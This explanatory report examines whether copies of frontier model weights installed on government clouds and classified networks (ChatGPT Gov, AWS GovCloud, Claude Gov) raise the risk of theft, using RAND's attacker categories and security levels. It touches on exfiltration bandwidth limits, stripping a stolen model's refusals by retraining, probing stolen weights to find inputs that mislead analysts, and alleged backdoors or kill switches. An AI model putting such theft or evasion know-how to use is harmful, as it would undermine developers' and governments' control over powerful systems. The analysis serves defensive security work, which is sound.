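# Frontier AI models on government networks: do the extra copies make weight theft more likely?

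## Model weights, copies of them, and the security levels used to judge their protection

Developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now supply government agencies as well as companies and the public. Some agencies use a model over a network, as other customers do. Others want it for documents that may not leave a government system, so the developer or a contractor installs a copy in a cloud reserved for government, on a classified network, or on government-owned computers. Every installed copy includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. Whether government copies make theft more likely depends on how well each site guards its copy and on whether government work changes security at the developer.

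### What a thief gets with the weights

A large language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them. Training adjusts the weights until the program predicts text well and follows instructions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights because they are the product of all the computing, data and research that went into training. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, and enough hardware to run it. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and perhaps possible to work out from them. It estimated that running models of that generation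 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

Most of a developer's control over how people use a model lies outside the weights. A customer's request passes through the developer's servers, where software can screen and log it, check the answer, and flag the account of anyone who keeps asking for help with a weapon so that staff can close it. A thief who runs the weights on private machines avoids these controls. Training does build refusals into the weights, so a stolen copy keeps them, but the thief can remove them with a little more training, at a small fraction of the original cost and with nobody watching. The developer also can't recall or correct a stolen copy. RAND concluded that abuse of a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

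Inference, or running a trained model to answer requests, requires the weights to be in the memory of the machines running the model, because they use the weights to compute each token of the answer. A customer who calls the model over a network exchanges only text with it and does not receive the weights. An agency that wants to run the model on an air-gapped network, one with no direct connection to the internet, needs a copy of the weights on that network.

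The weights of a leading model can fill terabytes of storage, which gives defenders some help. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise weights or pass them on in conversation, and that they are harder to move out unnoticed than an idea. Engineers can take advantage of this by capping how much data may leave the server. In one of RAND's examples, researchers may run any code they like on the weights, but the server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. That is roughly a third of one per cent of a one-terabyte model. RAND advised setting caps with a wide margin, since a thief might get by with a compressed version of each weight or with only part of the model. Each cap protects only the copy behind it, so every additional site needs its own.

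### Four ways for an agency to get a model

Agencies obtain frontier models under four broad arrangements, which differ in who holds the weights.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What the agency's use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's remote service | The developer and its usual cloud supplier | No new site; requests and answers cross the network |
| Government region of a commercial cloud | A cloud company, in data centres set apart for government customers | A copy outside the developer's ordinary service |
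| Classified cloud | A cloud company or contractor with security-cleared staff, on a network closed to the public internet | A copy that the developer's ordinary staff may be unable to reach |
| Government-owned hardware | The agency, or a contractor that runs its computers | A copy on machines that neither the developer nor its cloud supplier owns |

Even the remote service involves more than one organisation. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 post in which OpenAI stated that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, its technology partner. Outside customers got access through an interface that kept the weights under control. A popular model also runs on many groups of machines at once, each with the weights in memory. The developer's master and serving copies can together be called the core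 weights, and a government copy adds to what is already a large number of copies. The host, the organisation that operates the machines, usually matters more than the number. A thousand replicas under one security team share most of their strengths and weaknesses, whereas a copy under another host has different administrators, suppliers and physical entrances.

The third arrangement brought Anthropic's Claude onto the US Defense Department's classified networks. Fortune (2026) traced this to a 2024 deal with the data-analysis contractor Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which both provided the infrastructure. The fourth arrangement covers cases such as a supercomputer at a national laboratory.

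Two sets of government labels recur in these deployments. The United States classifies information as Secret if its disclosure would seriously damage national security, and as Top Secret if the damage would be exceptionally grave. Some intelligence is also marked Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which restricts it to people cleared for that compartment. The Defense Department grades cloud services by Impact Level (IL), according to the data they may hold. IL5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and IL6 covers data classified Secret. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a set of proposed controls for AI developers, describes IL6 as layers of requirements on top of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. One layer is FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. All these labels concern the protection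 of government data. The same safeguards also protect a model's weights, but the people who wrote the rules did not have in mind a multi-terabyte file owned by a private company.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of the vocabulary for weight security comes from the 2024 RAND report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report defines five categories of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at a given level can likely stop an attacker in the category with the same number. The report also lists 38 ways of getting at weights, from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and gives experts' estimates of how likely each type of attacker is to succeed with each method. One of the 38 is taking the weights from an additional,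 less secure copy.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it | Estimated success in exploiting a less secure extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | 20–40% |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | 20–40% |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | 40–60% |
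| OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | Over 80% |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Over 80% |

The percentages are rounded expert judgements about an ordinary technology company with only SL1 protection, not estimates of the chance that a spy steals a model from a guarded government data centre. "Success" means a step towards the weights, which may fall well short of stealing them. The percentages do suggest that attackers with small budgets, as well as states, could reach neglected copies. Direct access to a stockpile of unknown software flaws, by comparison, got the lowest score for OC1 to OC3.

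RAND offered the security levels as benchmarks for calibration and said explicitly that they are not a standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL5 means only that an organization could plausibly claim to thwart most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

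RAND considered five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, public access through an interface, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model independently. Running a model on government-owned hardware is on-premises deployment. Running it in a classified cloud is similar, because a contractor or cloud company operates the machines and the developer may have little access.

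### Why an extra copy matters

RAND argues that different kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights, so strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. Even if a developer secures its main system comprehensively, a thief can take any less secure copy that exists elsewhere.

The examples come from ordinary data breaches. Someone stole a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs that held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers found backups of Uber's user databases, which the company kept outside its main production systems under weaker protection. In both cases the organisation had put its effort into protecting its main store of data, and the loss came from somewhere else.

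A government copy resembles these cases only in part. RAND defined the problem as copies that the security team does not know about or has not invested in securing. A copy on a classified network is installed deliberately, under a contract, with a named host and probably an accreditation. RAND's argument still applies in full if the government site is weaker than the developer's own systems against some type of attacker. If the site is at least as strong, the copy still adds people and machines that could fail, but it does not offer the easy way in that the laptop and the backups did.

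RAND's advice on copies grows stricter with each security level. At SL2, it recommends that developers centralise all copies on a limited number of access-controlled, monitored systems, because many other protections depend on knowing where the copies are. At SL3, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed locations. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new data centre or duplicate of a production model, and no more than 20 people can make copies. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless very few people had it, while others found sharp cuts unnecessary or impractical. A new host adds its own administrators to the number of people with access.

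RAND did not fully resolve a tension between its security benchmarks and on-premises deployment. Its SL3 benchmark allows no third-party service to have access to the weights, and SL4 extends the ban to any third party. On-premises deployment, by definition, puts the weights on a third party's machines, so it can meet these benchmarks only if the host can run the model without being able to read the weights. RAND's answer at SL5 was a sealed device that performs inference and cannot output the weights. RAND expected on-premises deployments to use such a device but knew of nobody who had built one. The nearest existing technology is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and releases the keys only to verified software. Without similar protection, the security of a government copy depends on the host's honesty and competence in a way that SL3 already rules out.

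### Additions to the framework since 2024

Several later works have extended RAND's scheme, but none has replaced it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to the techniques behind a model, which exist in people's heads as well as in code and documents. It renames the original scale "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5) to distinguish it from a new scale for insights, which it describes as building on the original. It also notes that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. A thief may therefore gain a little more than the model. The older names remain in use, even at RAND, whose *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for running trained models under protection from the most capable states, aims for "Security Level 5".

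*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. It comes from a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft places all sensitive work on an air-gapped network and keeps the weights in smaller enclaves within it. Each enclave is inside a single facility and has a physical limit on outgoing data, so a thief who got past all the other protections would still struggle to move the file. The draft's main use case is a developer whose AI systems are close to automating AI research. Its network serves model development, training and internal deployment, which is a different problem from protecting a copy that a customer runs.

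The *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from IL6, the level at which government clouds are approved to hold Secret data, then changes some selections and adds new controls. Thiergart and colleagues promise a detailed mapping from IL6 to SL5 in later revisions of the draft. IL6 approval is therefore a base for building SL5, but the two are not equivalent, and IL6 approval does not establish that a model is protected against the top operations of the most capable states.

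Official guidance specific to AI data centres is at an earlier stage. According to the law firm Wiley's note *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the US standards agency NIST has issued a draft, SP 800-239, analysing the threats and challenges that future security guidelines will have to address.

### Two opposed claims about government copies

The argument that government copies raise the risk of theft starts from RAND's point about independent paths. A thief needs only one copy, and each new host adds administrators who might take a bribe, suppliers whose products might contain a hidden flaw, and a channel for delivering updates. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and a second organisation has insiders whom the developer did not hire and cannot monitor. Foreign intelligence services also already try to get into classified networks for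 the documents on them, so a model installed there is on a network that the most capable attackers have reason to target anyway.

The opposing case has two separate parts, and the first concerns the site. Classified facilities have guards, vetted staff and no connection to the internet, and few people claim that developers are as well protected. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a report that found neither existing data centres nor the AI companies themselves secure enough to prevent theft by nation-state-level attackers. This is a press account of a report that drew partly on insiders' testimony, but it agrees with RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach. RAND's own benchmarks also draw on government practice. RAND gives AWS GovCloud, Amazon's government region, as an example of a suitably dedicated cloud for SL3. It includes controls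 on a par with FedRAMP High in SL4, and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI material in SL5. Each of these is one measure among dozens, so having it does not by itself bring a site up to that level, but they still indicate that a government site may be more secure than a commercial one.

Government customers can also demand better security from the developer as a condition of sale, and can offer help that developers cannot buy. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough for SL5 and suggest classified contracts as one route to government assistance. A separate RAND study sketched a programme in which the government would authorise AI developers for federal use, as one of several ways to raise security standards. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, goes further and proposes a national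 effort to reach SL5, the top level. These are proposals and expectations, and none of them documents a developer whose core weights became safer because it had a government contract.

A well-guarded government site protects the copy inside it but leaves the developer's copy as exposed as before, so on its own it can at best add very little risk. Total risk falls only if government work also reduces the risk to the developer's copy by more than the new copies add. The claim that extra copies make theft more likely is much weaker if the developer's own systems remain much easier to attack, since a thief would have little reason to attack a classified network for the same file. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the facts of particular deployments and on whether security measures for the government's copy are also adopted for the developer's.

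### What to establish about each deployment

Four questions bring out those facts.

1. Where do the weights sit? A product with "government" in its name may run on a copy in an agency's own data centre or on weights that never left the developer's cloud supplier. Only a new copy, or a move to a different host, changes the opportunities for theft.

2. Who administers the machines? Administrators can often read whatever a machine holds in memory, unless the hardware prevents it. It matters whether they work for the developer, a cloud company, a contractor or the agency, who vetted them, and whether the developer can see what they do.

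3. How do updates arrive? Developers replace their models every few months, and each new version means another transfer of weights. On a connected cloud the transfer can run over an encrypted link. On an air-gapped network somebody has to bring the file across the gap, by physical media or a controlled connection, and the old version needs secure deletion. A site that rarely updates has fewer transfers to protect and an ageing model that is worth less to steal.

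4. What would a thief gain? If the government copy is identical to the version that the developer serves to the public, a thief can choose between the two and will prefer the easier target. A government variant, trained further for government users, may have something the public version lacks, such as fewer refusals on classified subjects or better performance on intelligence work. That gives an attacker a reason to go after the government site in particular.

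A thief would gain nothing by stealing the weights of some models, because several developers publish the weights of some of their models for anyone to download. RAND excluded such models from its study because securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. An agency that installs one on a classified network must still protect its own documents and prevent tampering with the model, but the installation creates no new opportunity for weight theft. If the agency then trains the model further on its own data, the modified weights are no longer public, and the same four questions apply to them.

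## ChatGPT Gov: an agency-hosted application on cloud-hosted weights

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT for US government agencies, on 28 January 2025. At launch it used GPT-4o. It works much like ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large businesses, and lets staff save and share conversations, upload files and build custom assistants. The main difference, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), is that an agency installs it in its own area of Microsoft's Azure cloud, either the ordinary commercial cloud or the separate Azure Government. The application runs on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

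OpenAI called this "self-hosting", but the agency hosts only the ChatGPT application, which calls a model elsewhere. The application runs in the agency's Azure tenant, an area with the agency's own users, storage and access rules, on computers that Microsoft owns. GovCIO Media's *OpenAI Eyes Fed Efficiency With ChatGPT Gov* said that agencies could now host AI models on premises, but neither the model nor the application is on the agency's premises. The same article quotes OpenAI's government sales lead, Felipe Millon, who was more exact: "we give the customers the container images". A container image is a package holding a program, in this case the ChatGPT application, and the other software it needs to run.

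### One request, from the agency to the model and back

1. An employee signs in and types a question. The application in the agency's tenant receives it and saves the conversation in the agency's workspace.

2. The application sends the question, with any earlier messages or file contents the model needs, to an Azure OpenAI endpoint, the network address that accepts requests. Microsoft supports private endpoints, so this traffic can stay off the public internet.

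3. Microsoft's machines, which have the weights in memory, compute the answer.

4. The answer returns as text, and the application displays and stores it.

The agency hosts the application and the stored conversations, and Microsoft hosts the model. In a post on securing its AI platform, Microsoft describes Azure OpenAI as "100% hosted by Microsoft on its own servers", with the models running in Azure virtual machines and customers reaching them through an interface. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* similarly says that deploying a hosted model from its wider catalogue creates an interface to a model that Microsoft hosts and manages. Neither document states outright that customers never receive the weights, but this is a safe inference because the service exchanges only requests and answers with the customer. The arrangement appears to be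 current, as *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) still described Azure OpenAI as Microsoft-operated in August 2026.

Microsoft tells customers that models they fine-tune, or train further on their own data, are theirs and stay in their tenant. But in the catalogue's hosted service, customers use a fine-tuned model through the same kind of interface as the original, so owning the model does not give them the file.

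OpenAI has no part in running the model here. Microsoft's post rules out any access to or from the model's developer, and Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* says that OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts or answers. The security of the weights used by ChatGPT Gov therefore depends on Microsoft's administrators and monitoring.

### What another agency adds

When a second agency installs ChatGPT Gov, it adds its own application, store of conversations and files, and credentials for calling the model. All of these are worth attacking, because the conversations may hold sensitive government material and a thief can use the credentials to query the model in the agency's name. But the second agency can use the copy of the weights that already serves the first. Serving a hundred agencies in one cloud region may require loading the weights onto more machines, but not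 adding another host.

Stolen credentials are also much less useful than stolen weights, because the provider can cancel them. In its comment to the US government on open model weights, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were misusing GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been able to run the models on their own hardware. However, government accounts may have fewer safeguards against misuse than other accounts. When Microsoft first offered the service to Azure Government customers in 2023, it recommended that they apply to change the content filters and turn off prompt logging, to keep government data out of the commercial cloud's records. An intruder using an account with logging turned off would leave less evidence at Microsoft.

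Running inference in a new cloud region, by contrast, requires a copy of the weights in that region. Microsoft avoided making a government copy in 2023, when it first offered government customers access to OpenAI's models through Azure. The models stayed in the commercial cloud, and queries from Azure Government reached them over Microsoft's own encrypted network. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the same separation and quoted an analyst who thought it hampered the offer.

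Government copies came later. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed a GPT-4 model on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies, and in April 2025 Microsoft announced that Azure OpenAI had approval for US government data at every classification level. When ChatGPT Gov launched between those two dates, OpenAI was still evaluating whether to extend it to Azure's classified regions. The weights had therefore reached a classified network before the application did, and their arrival, rather than the launch of ChatGPT Gov, gave thieves another place to steal them from.

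### From one outside company to several

In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it deployed its "most powerful AI models as services" and did not distribute their weights beyond itself and Microsoft (OpenAI, 2023). The full text is broader than VentureBeat's account, which connected the statement to unreleased models. Semafor's *Facing more nimble rivals, OpenAI won’t bend … yet* (2023) reported that some customers had asked to run the models on other clouds or on their own servers, and that OpenAI had no immediate plans to allow it.

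OpenAI's next update on the same commitments, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), does not repeat the statement. It describes investment in protecting unreleased weights but does not say who holds them. The omission proves little, but Microsoft had stopped being OpenAI's exclusive data-centre provider in January 2025, as Deccan Herald noted in a later story about OpenAI's suppliers.

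OpenAI's lists of sub-processors, the outside companies that handle its customers' data, give a rough measure of the expansion that followed. OpenAI (2025) named only Microsoft as a cloud infrastructure provider in the list that took effect on 30 April 2025. That July, Reuters' *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025) reported that OpenAI had added Google and also relied on Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. By 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed six providers: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cerebras, a maker of AI chips. Over the same period, the number of countries where Microsoft might process the data rose from 16 to 23.

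These lists concern customer data, and a cloud supplier could store conversations without running a model, so they don't prove that each company has the weights. Still, OpenAI went to these companies for computing capacity, and a company that runs inference must have the weights on its machines. The number of outside holders therefore appears to have risen from one to as many as six in under two years, mostly to serve ordinary customers. The lists also leave out copies on government-owned machines, such as OpenAI's reasoning model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

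Amazon is the one case where government demand clearly mattered. After January 2025, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still restricted which clouds could sell its models. The two companies agreed an exception for national security customers in autumn 2025, according to *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (Reuters, published by CNA, March 2026). OpenAI then signed a deal to sell to US agencies through AWS for classified and unclassified work, partly to support its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. The general restriction ended only on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could serve all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs to 2032, so the new hosts add to Microsoft's copies.

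OpenAI kept some control over what AWS may do with its models. ZDNet Korea's *오픈AI-AWS 동맹, 美 기밀 클라우드까지 진출…AI 수주전 재편* (2026), citing foreign press reports, said that OpenAI chooses which models to supply, gets notice before AWS enables them for intelligence agencies and other sensitive customers, and can require extra safeguards for particular deployments. If the report is right, OpenAI could withhold its most valuable weights from a site with weak security, but it would need to know enough about the site to judge that.

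### OpenAI's models in AWS GovCloud

AWS GovCloud is Amazon's pair of cloud regions, one in the western US and one in the east, for US government customers and regulated industries. Its first OpenAI models arrived on 29 April 2026. AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows that these were open-weight models, which anyone could already download for free.

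The first closed model, GPT-5.4, followed in the western region on 3 June. AWS (2026) promised that customers' data "stays in-partition", meaning within a group of Amazon regions kept separate from the rest. If the data never leaves GovCloud, the model must run there, so GovCloud must hold the weights. Three weeks later the models were approved at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). On 24 August, two newer models became available in both regions, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

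Amazon was also adding OpenAI's models to its commercial regions at the time. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 models now available* (2026), dated 11 June, announced their availability in a northern Virginia region that serves all kinds of customers. Amazon therefore runs OpenAI's models for the general public as well as in GovCloud, and a thief who wanted to steal the weights from Amazon could target either the commercial or the government regions.

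The latest dated position of each product is as follows.

| Product | Latest status | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | On offer in late November 2026, on Azure OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Azure OpenAI in Azure Government | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna available from 9 September 2026 | Microsoft |
| Azure OpenAI in classified regions | Approved at all classification levels, April 2025 | Microsoft |
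| OpenAI models in AWS GovCloud | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in both regions from 24 August 2026 | Amazon |
| OpenAI models in AWS classified regions | Covered by the deal announced in March 2026 | Amazon, once installed |
| ChatGPT and OpenAI API, FedRAMP versions | Approved at FedRAMP 20x Moderate, as of late November 2026 | OpenAI and its cloud suppliers |

The Azure Government entry comes from Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). The announcement does not specify which data centres hold the weights, but it does not mention a connection to the commercial cloud like the one in the 2023 design. The entries for ChatGPT Gov and the FedRAMP versions come from OpenAI's government page. The page's table of security approvals omits ChatGPT Gov, which fits the design because each agency authorises its own installation.

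Self-hosting may become less attractive. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced that government bodies would pay half price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month. The offer includes ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI runs itself. An agency that chooses it has less to maintain and creates no government copy of the weights.

None of these government copies seems to offer a thief anything special. Microsoft says Azure OpenAI runs the same models as OpenAI's own service, and the models in the government clouds have tended to be older than the best on general sale. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI was offering its flagship, Astra, to developers on Amazon's commercial service (OpenAI, 2026), while the latest announcements for Azure Government and GovCloud concerned the GPT-5.6 family. Newer models may have reached the government regions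 since, but in the autumn of 2026 the government clouds were not the best targets for a thief seeking OpenAI's best weights.

### The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key

Microsoft runs the model behind ChatGPT Gov, so its security record matters. The most serious evidence against Microsoft is an intrusion in May and June 2023, when hackers whom the company linked to China read the email of senior US officials.

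When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system issues a token, a small digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. Other services accept the token if the signature is valid. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016 that was meant only for consumer accounts. Because of a software flaw, Microsoft's business email service also accepted tokens signed with that key for company and government accounts. The hackers could therefore forge tokens without needing anyone's password. They got into mailboxes, including the commerce secretary's, at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

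In April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, and had no automatic system to take over. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. When the review was published, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

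The Board did not report any theft of model weights, and the stolen key alone would not have allowed one. A forged sign-in token lets an attacker act as a customer, and customers of Azure OpenAI can't download the model. A thief would need access to Microsoft's internal storage or to the machines that run inference. A signing key is also tiny, so its theft is much harder to notice than the theft of a model.

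The breach is more worrying as evidence about Microsoft's own security. A signing key is among the secrets that a cloud company has most reason to protect, yet state-backed attackers took one and Microsoft could not work out how. The key also worked across many customers' accounts, so an agency could not protect itself from a failure at Microsoft by managing its own tenant carefully. Together, these facts make it hard to treat Microsoft's hosting as proof that Azure's copies of OpenAI's weights are safe from the most capable states, though they don't show that the copies are easy to steal.

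Microsoft responded with the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme that it began in November 2023 and expanded after the Board's report. Microsoft tied part of senior executives' pay to security, moved its signing keys into hardware security modules (devices that sign tokens without releasing the key), and automated key replacement. It later moved the signing service for consumer accounts onto confidential computing. These changes address the failures that the Board identified, but most of the evidence for them comes from Microsoft's own progress reports, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025. The changes also protect weights only indirectly, by making it harder to impersonate someone with access. Weights can't be kept inside a hardware security module as signing keys can, because a large model is far too big.

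## Claude Gov: a separate variant on classified clouds

OpenAI appears to supply the same models through government clouds as it does to the public. Anthropic built separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security agencies, so stealing one would give a thief a model that Anthropic does not sell to the public. Anthropic also spent much of 2026 in court against the Defense Department. The filings describe in detail who can reach a model after the developer has delivered it, which developers and governments don't usually discuss in public.

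### The models and their hosts

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (June 2025) introduced models that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using. Only people who work in classified environments could have access. Anthropic said that, compared with ordinary Claude, the models refuse less when handling classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter for national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. The announcement gave no test scores, so outsiders cannot judge how large the improvements are.

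The change in refusals was needed because commercial versions of Claude may decline to work on a classified document even when the person asking is entitled to read it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had a similar problem in 2025, when ordinary Claude refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

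The Defense Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic named two partners that July, when it announced an agreement with the Pentagon's AI office worth up to $200 million. Palantir had integrated Claude into military and intelligence work on classified networks, and Claude Gov ran on AWS infrastructure. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* noted that government customers could already use two Claude 3 models through AWS. But a classified region has its own administrators and network, so it is a separate place to attack even when the same company already hosts other Claude models.

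It is less clear whether Palantir holds any weights. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Maven may just have sent requests to a model on Amazon's machines, much as ChatGPT Gov sends them to Microsoft's. However, the court described Anthropic's role as providing the model either to the Department or to a primary defence contractor, which suggests that a contractor sometimes receives the weights. If Palantir does, it is a second host, and its staff and systems must be secured too.

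The public evidence on security levels is also incomplete. In June 2025, the government authorised Claude for unclassified work at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5. Palantir announced that its 2024 deal with Anthropic and AWS put Claude in Palantir's IL6 environment, which handles data up to Secret. The evidence for Top Secret comes from an unnamed person familiar with the product, who told Nextgov/FCW that Claude Gov could operate at that level. This is consistent with Anthropic's own phrase about the highest level. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allows the company to support classified projects, but it does not measure how well any host guards the weights.

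### How a variant differs from the original model

A developer makes a variant by training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight and produces a new file as large as the original. Another method uses less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model's weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product has the same dimensions as W. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% as many.

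Anthropic did not explain in its announcement which method it used to produce Claude Gov. According to the court record, neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot update Claude like conventional software and must instead train a new model that completely replaces the old one. This suggests that the hosts receive a full set of weights each time. Anthropic could still have used an adapter, because a developer can add BA to W before delivery and send a single full-sized file.

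The choice of method hardly changes what is at risk at an air-gapped site, because an adapter cannot run without the original weights, so the whole model has to be on the network either way. A separate adapter would be much easier to smuggle out, though. Under the cap in RAND's example, about 3.5 gigabytes a year, a one-terabyte model would take nearly three centuries to remove, while an adapter a third of one per cent as large would take about 11 months. The adapter would be useful only to someone who had already obtained the matching original weights, for example from Anthropic's own systems.

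### What the variant adds to a theft

Most of Claude Gov's value to a thief would come from the capabilities it shares with ordinary Claude. Further training of this kind usually changes a model's behaviour more than its underlying abilities, so the thief would get nearly all the capability of the model Anthropic started from. The announcement does not name that model. If it was older than the version on general sale, the thief would gain more by stealing the newer one.

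Fewer refusals would probably save a thief little work because, as RAND noted, retraining can cheaply remove refusals from any stolen model. The change Anthropic described is also fairly narrow, since it concerned classified information, and Anthropic said Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. If a thief wanted help with a biological weapon, Claude Gov might refuse just as ordinary Claude does, and the thief would still have to retrain it.

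Crude retraining can make a model's answers worse, and Anthropic presumably relaxed the refusals more carefully than a thief would. Anthropic's version would therefore help a thief who lacked skilled engineers, but such a group is unlikely to break into a classified network. A foreign intelligence service is a more plausible thief, and it could do the retraining itself.

Such a service might value the other improvements more. Skill with intelligence reports and cybersecurity data would be useful to any spy agency. Fewer would benefit from the language training, because US agencies presumably want help with their adversaries' languages, which those adversaries' analysts already speak.

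A rival service might also want Claude Gov because American analysts depended on it. Scientific American described its work on classified networks as turning a flood of unstructured information into readable intelligence. Someone with the weights could test the model unobserved, as often as they liked, to find the kinds of document it misreads. They could also calculate which changes to a text would most mislead it. Tests on ordinary Claude would be less reliable, since the two models may react differently. The weights would be less useful for this once the agencies changed models.

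Anthropic trained the Claude Gov models and presumably kept their weights, so a thief might still find it easier to steal them from Anthropic than from the government site. The July 2025 agreement, however, provided for prototypes fine-tuned on Defense Department data. If the Department kept the resulting weights only on its own networks, a thief would have to steal them from there.

### Who controls a copy after delivery

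The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude under its terms of use. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk. The government can use this label to exclude a supplier whose products might allow sabotage or spying.

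The Pentagon's written case largely concerned Anthropic's control over Claude. In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. Anthropic's access to delivered copies therefore became an issue in two lawsuits.

Anthropic denied having any such access. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the appeals court in Washington, quotes evidence that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch". Anthropic staff cannot log into a Department system to change or stop a running model, and they cannot see how the Department uses it. The Department may give cleared Anthropic engineers access, but it supervises their work. Michael argued in a declaration that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery.

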